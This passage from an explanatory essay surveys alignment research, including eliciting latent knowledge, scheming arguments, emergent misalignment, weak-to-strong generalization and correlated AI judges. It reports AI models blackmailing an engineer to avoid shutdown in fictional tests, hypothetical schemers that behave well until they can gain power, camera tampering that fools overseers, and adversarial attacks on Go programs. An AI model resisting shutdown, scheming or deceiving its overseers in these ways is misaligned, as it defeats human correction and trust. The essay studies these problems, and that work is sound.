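Nim is a much simpler game than Go. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Its complete solution dates from 1901. Each heap's size can be written as a sum of different powers of two, and the player to move is in a losing position exactly when every power appears an even number of times across the heaps. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the sums are 1, 2+1, 4+1, 4+2+1 and 8+1. The 1 appears five times and the 8 once, so the player to move can win by taking the whole heap of 9, which leaves four 1s, two 2s and two 4s.

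Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained programs to play Nim using the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go through self-play. The network learned to identify the winning side in about 90 percent of positions with five heaps and just over 60 percent with six, but with seven it did about as well as chance. The seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions, far fewer than chess or Go. The seven-heap program still got better at beating its own earlier versions for a while before its progress stalled.

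Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which can win from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position that can arise. A champion can succeed by steering each game into familiar positions. From the starting position, the five-heap Nim program gave the winning move a probability of 97.9 percent. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap, it gave 97.4 percent to taking eight. More search didn't help, as only about nine of roughly 4.2 million simulated continuations began with the winning move.

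This happened because the search explores moves less when the network gives them a low probability. A confident mistake can therefore prevent the search from collecting the evidence that would correct it, much as the greedy learner in the bandit problem stopped trying the better arm after an early failure.

Zhou and Riis attribute the difficulty to parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. In Go, seeing part of the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead, but in Nim, hiding a small part can make the rest uninformative. To test this explanation, they replaced the five-heap network with a table that had a separate entry for each position, and the program chose good moves about twice as accurately. They also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps, which makes removing one counter at a time the best strategy. With the same network and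 training, the program learned this strategy within ten rounds.

The experiments used small networks and little search during training, and Zhou and Riis don't claim that self-play can never master Nim. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* describes a partial remedy that Riis developed later, which is to give the network the previous position as well as the current one. The network can then learn how to respond to the opponent's last move, whereas with only the current position it tends to stay near chance.

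### Average strength and the worst case

A low average error does not limit how badly a system performs in its worst cases. Suppose a Go program makes 125 moves per game and blunders fatally in one of every million positions it meets in ordinary play. It would lose about one game in 8,000 to this flaw, which would barely affect its rating. But an opponent who could steer every game into such a position would win nearly every time.

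Testing on ordinary games has the same limitation. If a program plays 1,000 of them without a fatal blunder, we can be 95 percent confident that such blunders occur in fewer than about 0.3 percent of ordinary games. But we learn little about games against someone who is looking for a flaw, because the test didn't sample those games.

Some weaknesses are bound to exist, since no feasible computation can play Go perfectly and every computable predictor fails on some sequence. The ring attack is more troubling because it uses a simple pattern that novices can learn to defend against.

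Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a reliable system, because the programs far surpass people, an opponent has few legal moves, and training already consists of playing against an opponent. They expect robustness to be harder in more open-ended applications. Wang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They suggest that training against a varied population of opponents, or using the methods behind successful poker programs, might produce more robust systems.

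So the win rates don't carry over to other kinds of AI, and a system without an adversary may almost never encounter a situation that exposes its weakness. But an overseer can't conclude from a system's strength, or from years of good performance, that it has no such weakness. Finding the original ring attack took more than 2,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor, but a person could then use it without a computer.

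Checking ordinary games with a different kind of program can also reveal a serious blind spot. Zhou and Riis describe a game between the chess program Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero. At one point, Leela Chess Zero failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. They say a conventional chess program's search would typically find it almost instantly.

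## What decides how a system behaves where nobody has checked it?

KataGo's self-play did not teach it to judge rings of stones correctly, so its inductive bias determined how its network judged them. In every trained system, training shapes behaviour in the cases that developers check, and inductive bias determines behaviour in the rest. In Go, the final score eventually reveals a wrong judgement. Goals are harder to check, because systems with different goals can behave identically in every case that anyone has looked at.

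### The same training, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) created this situation on purpose in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two copies of a small language model, training both further on the same limited set of conversations, in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because the cheeses are affordable, because they are American, or just as a matter of taste. Before the fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values.

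The copy with the affordability documents then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy with the pro-American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the cheese conversations were identical, the difference came from the documents, which in effect gave each copy a different inductive bias. The documents had less effect without the cheese conversations.

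The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no method can provably generalize from examples of human judgements to every new situation without assumptions about the form of human values. Machines may still be able to learn human values in practice, because the same argument applies to recognizing cats in photographs, which machines do well by relying on assumptions that nobody has fully written down. But people can see whether a new photograph shows a cat, while they may disagree or be unsure about a new moral question.

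### Telling what people want from how they err

Human behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what people want, because people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R, which assigns a value to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

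Suppose a woman takes cake in the office canteen on workdays and fruit at weekends. Here are four explanations:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helper who believed this would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever she takes that day | Picks what she wants most | Cake on workdays, fruit at weekends |
| Whatever she leaves that day | Picks what she wants least | Fruit on workdays, cake at weekends |
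| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Anything |
| Fruit every day | Picks well when rested, gives in to cake when tired | Fruit every day |

All four predict her choices perfectly, so watching her for longer can't eliminate any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and they prove that any reward function is still compatible with any behaviour. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the behaviour. They also cite a theorem about how badly the helper can do if it doesn't know the reward function. Whatever the helper does, its result under some reward function falls short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

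A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't help here, although it made learning possible in the no-free-lunch setting. The shortest program that describes the correct planner p and reward function R for a person can be run to produce her behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into the explanation "she wants exactly what she does". This explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the correct one. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives another explanation that is about as simple. If −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who pursues her goals competently from someone who wants the opposite and gets everything wrong.

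Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the correct explanation is considerably more complex than these empty ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people are willing to pay, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, a strict preference for simplicity would favour the wrong explanations. But their argument depends on the programming language, since one could design a language that gives the correct explanation the shortest code, just as one could alter Solomonoff's universal computer to favour a particular sequence.

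Yet people work out one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that tired people choose worse than rested ones. Many existing methods assume instead that people usually pick the better option and otherwise slip at random. This works when mistakes are random, but these methods treat a systematic error as a preference. If the woman gives in to cake every workday, they will infer that she wants cake.

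The helper could also ask her. But her answer is also behaviour, and to take it at face value, the helper has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. This is usually reasonable, although even the order of questions can change what people say they value. A system trained on human writing has a lot of evidence about which choices people regard as mistakes, but it needs a similar assumption to use that evidence. So people can still build a useful helper, but the theorem implies that it can't learn what people want without some starting assumptions about how they go wrong.

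### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would believe

An overseer might avoid guessing at a system's goals by asking it factual questions about what its actions will do. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training a system to answer honestly runs into the same difficulty. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery and sensors, including a camera. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans might produce good footage by tampering with the camera.

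To predict that footage, the system must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a component, the reporter, that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, so the reporter must generalize from those cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator converts what the system represents into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage.

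| What happens | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Still there | Still there |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it after rigging the camera | Gone | Still there |

If the training data contain only cases that people judge correctly, both reporters get a perfect score. If people mislabel even a few cases, the simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

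Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make training prefer the translator. The translator needs a kind of dictionary between the system's concepts and ours, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. Penalizing complexity favors the translator only if the dictionary is simpler than that model. The model has a fixed size, but the dictionary may grow as the system's concepts get further from ours. A system that represents the world as atoms, for example, would need a long entry for "how many people are in the room". Penalizing computing time has a similar weakness, though the translator gains something because it can reuse work the system has already done.

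Another proposal is to penalize reporters that wait for the predicted footage before answering, since an honest reporter should be able to answer earlier. A counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will steal it is still undecided. A reporter that answers as soon as it knows what people will believe can therefore answer before an honest one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter that only predicts what people will believe can earn this reward by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations compatible with the footage.

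These counterexamples only have to be possible, not likely, because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the system reasons. They thought it plausible that simple training on easy questions would produce the translator in many cases, but they considered the general problem open. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent.

### Does training favour hidden goals?

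A system could also pass every check deliberately. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "schemer" for an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a system has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it, and expect that behaving well now will help it later.

The counting argument for expecting schemers is that more goals would motivate scheming than would lead an AI to earn high reward without it. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time has a reason to behave well until it can make them freely, and so does one that wants staples. An AI that earns high reward without scheming needs a more specific goal, close to what training rewards. Training might therefore seem likely to produce a schemer.

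Carlsmith does not fully trust this step. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it doesn't follow that Bob ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Training may likewise favor some kinds of model over others. Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls a hazy version of the argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously unless there is some reason to think that training avoids them.

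Carlsmith is less impressed by the argument that schemers can have simpler goals. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up a millionth of the model, so a simpler goal could save at most that much. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning, such as working out that it should behave well for now. If that takes ten of the 10,000 steps the model can perform in sequence, it uses a tenth of a percent of them. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs the saved parameters, although he admits that this is a toy calculation, and parameters and steps aren't really comparable.

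The large number of possible scheming goals may also matter less than it seems. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming one, 100 training updates that each ruled out half of the remaining goals could overcome the imbalance, provided that training works against schemers. A schemer's goal might also not survive training. Carlsmith compares the schemer to someone who stacks bricks for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting her brain to make her better at stacking. She may end up caring about the bricks themselves. Overall, Carlsmith estimated about a 25 percent chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than people, aware of its situation, and trained by the ordinary methods of the time on long real-world tasks.

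Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability of schemers arising spontaneously at 0.1 percent or less. They point out that the counting argument for schemers would also show that neural networks can't generalize. One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems with 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that fit the examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those rules give wrong answers on other problems, but the network got new problems right. Researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training data and fail elsewhere, often with parameters close to those that ordinary training finds. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues showed that ordinary training avoids such networks because it has an inductive bias.

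Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of treating possibilities as equally likely when we know no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as it did when "uniform" gave two different estimates for the disease. They also doubt that training gives an AI a goal separate from its behaviour, because they see a goal as a summary of behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the theory of natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since either aim catches the same flies. Belrose and Pope answer that there is nothing more to determine, because a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet is, for practical purposes, aimed at the right thing.

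That answer works for a frog in its pond, but it is less reassuring to an overseer worried about unfamiliar situations, where black dots may not be flies. Belrose and Pope themselves list behaviour in such situations among the major open questions.

Commenters on the essay also replied that we should count the parameter settings that produce each behaviour, instead of counting behaviours. Many more settings produce simple behaviours, so this count correctly predicts that the addition network will generalize. It also turns the counting argument into an argument about simplicity. Another reply from commenters is that a network that has only memorized its examples fails on new problems, so we can observe that such networks are rare. A schemer that understands its situation would also solve the new problems, so solving them is little evidence about whether a network is scheming.

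Another commenter, more sympathetic to the essay, cites an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. This is good evidence that a little variety in training can correct a wrong goal when the program can't detect that it is being trained.

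*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of a counting argument, which concludes that the more numerous kind of outcome is likelier, provided there is no strong reason to expect the other kind. Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible outcomes of each kind doesn't by itself determine how likely that kind is, and Carlsmith largely agrees. But refuting an argument for expecting schemers doesn't justify putting their probability as low as 0.1 percent. Belrose and Pope would also need evidence that training actively selects against schemers. For example, they point out that networks tend to learn rules whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. This tendency is relevant, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to support such a low estimate.

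### How narrow training spreads

Experiments on existing models can show which lesson a model learns from ambiguous training data. For example, Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that models trained on insecure code misbehaved broadly, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Other kinds of narrow training have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found the effect after training models to stop refusing requests in specific domains.

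Examples of bad financial advice fit both a rule of giving bad advice about money and a rule of giving bad advice about everything. The broader rule has a shorter description because it needs no exception for other subjects. Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to produce than narrow misalignment, according to a summary in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several learning schedules on one narrow task, looking for a model that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. This fits the explanation, though their schedules may have missed a narrow solution.

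The misbehaviour spreads unevenly. Li, Dai and colleagues took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each question lay from the average representation of the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 without the harmful fine-tuning. The researchers grouped the questions and used each network's best-performing layer, so predictions for a single question are probably less reliable. Still, an overseer could use such measurements to decide where to look first.

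Closeness depends on form as well as content. When Li, Dai and colleagues presented the same material as computer code instead of advice, it produced about half as much misalignment. They also tested an earlier finding that misaligned models share an internal direction, a pattern of activity that researchers can subtract to make a model behave better. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). For bad medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Subtracting the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model behave worse. A detector built from one kind of misaligned model may therefore miss another kind.

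### Alignment training that carries over

Good behaviour can spread too, but it doesn't always. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied tests set in fictional scenarios where a model can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did this. Nearly all of their training in harmless behaviour had consisted of conversations, but in the tests they used tools and acted on their own. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on what they had learned from the internet and fiction about how AIs behave. One result that supports this is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

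Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

Another dataset did equally well with a twenty-eighth as much text. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself has no opportunity to misbehave. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without these revisions, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

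The effects of the two datasets differed more in separate automated audits of other kinds of situation. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on giving advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5. After training on near-copies of a test, a model can thus pass the test and still have most of the problem, which the test no longer detects.

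Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the material did not resemble the tests. In related experiments, such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. The audits are better evidence about unchecked behaviour than the original tests, because they sample situations unlike the training data. But they can't distinguish a model that acts on the reasons it learned from one that has learned which reasons its evaluators approve of, just as easy questions can't distinguish the translator from the simulator.

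Li, Wichers and colleagues got similar results with models from another developer. They trained two Qwen models on documents explaining a set of principles, then on ordinary conversations that followed those principles. In tests where an AI agent learns that a company may replace it, misbehaviour fell from 68 to 5 percent for one model and from 54 to 7 percent for the other. Neither kind of training alone came close to these reductions.

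They also compared a bare list of five rules with longer versions. Models trained on the bare list sometimes reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful actions, and one model did so in 20 percent of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12 percent, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2 percent. But explanatory documents may matter less when examples are plentiful. One of the Qwen models almost stopped misbehaving in these tests after training on up to 80,000 conversations that included the assistant's step-by-step reasoning, without having seen the documents.

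## Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger system without passing on its errors?

People could still tell good examples from bad ones in the alignment training that Kutasov and colleagues studied. Supervisors of a superhuman system sometimes won't be able to, so some of the examples they approve will be wrong, and a system that learns to match their approval perfectly will learn their mistakes too. But a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels sometimes does better than the weaker model, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization.

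### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

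In one test, AlexNet, an image network from 2012, classified 56.6 percent of photographs correctly. A much better network reached 74.9 percent when it learned from correct labels and 64.2 percent when it learned from AlexNet's labels. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, or 42 percent.

The main experiments used language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40 percent when the teacher was nearly as large as the student. When predicting which of several chatbot answers a human rater would prefer, students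 usually recovered only about 10 percent.

Students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns, on theoretical grounds, against training the student for too long on weak labels.

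Burns and colleagues got their best results on the language tasks by adding a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. The method works when the student already has the right answer. But the more a student overrides its supervisor, the more its behaviour depends on its own inductive bias. The method can't distinguish correcting a supervisor's mistake from ignoring what she wanted.

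By 2026, AI agents were searching for better methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two people spent a week tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference task and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it improved results by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

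Unlike a real overseer, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on the correct labels. The result shows that a weak teacher's labels can bring out nearly all of a stronger model's ability on a task, at least when someone can measure which methods succeed. It doesn't show how to choose a method when nobody knows the right answers.

### The misfit inequality

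Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple guarantee for learners that predict numbers:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

Error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the truth. Disagreement, or misfit, is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

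The theorem has three conditions. The set of rules the student can learn must be convex, meaning any weighted average of two rules in the set is also in it. The set must contain the true rule. The student must find the rule in the set closest to the teacher's.

The proof treats the truth, the teacher and the student as the corners of a triangle. Suppose the angle at the student's corner were less than 90 degrees. Then moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the teacher. The new position would still be in the set, because the set is convex, so the student would not have been the closest rule to the teacher. The angle must be at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

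The metal bar shows what the inequality does and doesn't promise. Suppose a teacher learns from five error-free readings and then labels points all along the bar, and a student learns only from those labels. Averaged over the whole bar, the results are:

| Teacher | Student | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour rule | Parabola | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
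| Straight line | Parabola | 1.87 | 0 | 1.87 |
| Neighbour rule | Straight line | 0.45 | 2.25 | 1.45 |

In the first row, the neighbour rule's predictions jump in steps. The student's parabola can't follow them, so it smooths them out and ends up close to the true profile. In the second row, the teacher predicts 2 degrees everywhere. A straight line is a parabola without curvature, so the student copies the teacher exactly, even though it could have represented the truth. The inequality still holds, but it guarantees no improvement. In the third row, none of the student's possible rules matches the truth, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the large disagreement comes from the student's own error.

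The inequality is attractive because an overseer can measure disagreement without knowing the truth. If its conditions hold, she knows the minimum amount by which the student has improved on her. She still doesn't know how much error remains, and she can't tell from the disagreement alone whether her case is in the first row or the third.

### Weaker conditions

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of labels. It adds error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the number of labels grows. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to classification, where the rules a model can learn usually don't form a convex set. Its student is a weighted average of k models, and the extra error vanishes as k grows.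 The guarantee requires penalizing the student for giving high probability to labels the teacher considers unlikely, whereas ordinary training penalizes it for giving low probability to labels the teacher considers likely.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither convexity nor a student whose rules include the truth. They average over repetitions of the whole procedure, in which both teacher and student vary, and obtain

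student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement + residual

The residual disappears if the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student. In one regression example, a large enough student provably matches that average.

In that ideal case, the student's expected squared error is lower than the teacher's by exactly the variance the student has averaged away. But the student keeps the teacher's statistical bias, which averaging can't remove.

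*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) also explains the improvement as a reduction in variance. Suppose a weak teacher identifies a car's make from the design of its body, while a strong student uses the logo. The teacher's mistakes then depend on details of the body that have little to do with the logo, so they look like random noise to the student. In the paper's formula, the student inherits the teacher's variance on the features they share and averages out most of the rest. If the teacher uses 50 features, the student uses 20, and 10 are shared, then with 2,000 labels the student's variance is proportional to 10 + (20/2,000) × 40 = 10.4, compared with 50 for the teacher. The analysis assumes that both models are good enough for bias to be negligible.

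### Two hundred mistakes in a thousand labels

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 pieces of code as safe or unsafe and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, about 80 percent of the labels are correct for every kind of code. A student that looks for what similar cases have in common can learn the correct rule, and more labels will help.

Now suppose that all 200 mistakes are on code that handles passwords, and that every label for such code is wrong. A student that learned the truth would disagree with a fifth of the labels, while one that learned to reverse the answer for password code would match them all. Training therefore favours the second student, and another 100,000 labels from the same supervisor would favour it more strongly.

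Testing the students on more of the supervisor's labels would be misleading, because a student that has learned the correct rule in the first case would match only 80 percent of them, while the student that has learned her mistake in the second would match 100 percent.

Many errors fall between these extremes. If there were 500 pieces of password code and the supervisor got 200 wrong, most of the labels would still be right, and a student that followed the majority would learn the correct answer. If there were only 300 pieces and the supervisor still got 200 wrong, the same student would learn the wrong answer. The outcome also depends on which types of case the student can recognize. If the supervisor mostly makes mistakes when the code has reassuring comments, a weak student that doesn't notice the comments will treat the mistakes as noise. A stronger student may notice the pattern and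 learn it, so a better learner can be worse at filtering out its supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues tested this with science questions. They trained one group of student models on labels from a teacher that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly. These students did not improve substantially on the teacher. Another group trained on equally accurate labels with random mistakes and became much more accurate than the labels. When the researchers added random mistakes to the first teacher's labels, students trained on them did not learn the random mistakes and were about as accurate as the first teacher.

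In a more extreme test, they wrote the teacher's answer into every question, so the student only had to copy it. Average recovery fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. Even with the extra confidence term, it fell from about 80 percent to 5 percent.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) makes the same point with a student that reproduces every weak label. This student fits its training data perfectly but does no better than its teacher, so improvement depends on which rules the student can learn and how it is trained. The online essay *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) compares the favourable case to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos, so it learns the intended text. The essay argues that a strong enough student with enough data would eventually learn the typos too, and proposes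 limiting the total influence of a weak teacher's labels.

### A test with systematic errors

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers whose errors follow a pattern. If most photographs of cows show pastures and most of camels show deserts, a weak teacher may rely on the background and mislabel a cow in a desert. Liu and colleagues varied how common such atypical pictures were in the teacher's training data and in the data the teacher labelled for the student.

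In a simplified model, the student provably outperforms the teacher if atypical examples make up the same share of both their training sets and there are enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels. Experiments on four sets of images showed a similar pattern. When the teacher had seen few atypical pictures, giving the student a more balanced set reduced its advantage over the teacher. Balanced data usually help a learner to ignore the background, but a balanced set also contains more of the pictures that this teacher labels badly.

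As a remedy, they retrained the student only on the cases where it was most confident, using a loss that penalizes it less when its confident answer contradicts the label. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, with average relative gains of 4 to 12 percent on the four image sets. When the teacher was biased and the student's data were balanced, selecting confident cases removed many of the atypical pictures, so part of the benefit probably came from training less on the teacher's unreliable labels.

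The strong model can also correct the weak labels before training on them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that this helps, but that the corrected labels generally keep some of the bias.

### From weak models to people

All these teachers were models or artificial sources of error. Burns and colleagues suggested having schoolchildren supervise a strong model, but left this to future work. It appears that no weak-to-strong experiment has yet used labels containing people's real mistakes and measured how many of those mistakes a stronger student learned.

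Encouragingly, their larger students copied the small models' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though training rewarded copying. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and they don't normally learn to imitate small, inaccurate models. Burns and colleagues therefore expect future systems to predict human mistakes much better than their students predicted a small model's. That would make it easier for training to produce the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described.

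Their students may also have had an easier task, because their training text probably included examples of people answering similar questions well. A superhuman system may have knowledge that no person has written down. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern, since the stronger network had never seen image labels before and still outperformed its teacher, but people could already classify images.

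The "correct" labels in the chatbot task were human preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict the raters, including any systematic errors they made. Recovering the whole gap on such a task therefore can't show that a system has gone beyond human judgement.

A supervisor's error rate can also rise once a system learns from her approval. Suppose she is wrong about one ordinary case in a hundred, always because she approves a certain kind of bad work. If training makes that kind of work half of what she sees, she will be wrong at least half the time, even if she is as careful as before. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, warns of a similar problem when AI systems choose which questions people have to answer. Asking the same question again doesn't remove a systematic error, so avoiding one requires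 asking a different question. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

A supervisor could instead label only the cases she is sure about and rely on the system to generalize to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this by training models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The training improved the models' results on average across all puzzles, but it didn't help on the hardest ones and sometimes made results slightly worse. On several language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

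## Can AI systems catch one another's mistakes?

A supervisor who can't judge a system's work herself could ask several other AI systems to judge it. Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently. All three are right in 51.2 percent of cases and exactly two are right in another 38.4 percent, so their majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. With enough such judges, the majority is almost always right. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, known as the jury theorem, in 1785.

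When three judges are each wrong in 20 percent of cases, the accuracy of their majority depends on how their mistakes overlap. If all three always err together, the majority is also wrong in 20 percent of cases. If exactly two err whenever any of them does, the majority is wrong in 30 percent. If no two ever err on the same case, the majority is always right.

Repeated runs of one model share its systematic errors. Models from different developers train on much of the same text, use similar network designs and go through similar post-training, so they also share much of their inductive bias. An overseer therefore can't treat them as fully independent checks on one another.

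Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones, which is the earlier formula for averaging correlated runs in another form. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21 when choosing the better of two answers, so they were worth about 3.5. At that correlation, no number of judges is worth more than about five. The same arithmetic applies to research by AI agents, whose results *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* expects to be more correlated than those of human researchers. If the errors in a hundred safety studies had a correlation of 0.2, the studies would count as about five.

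### How often models make the same mistake

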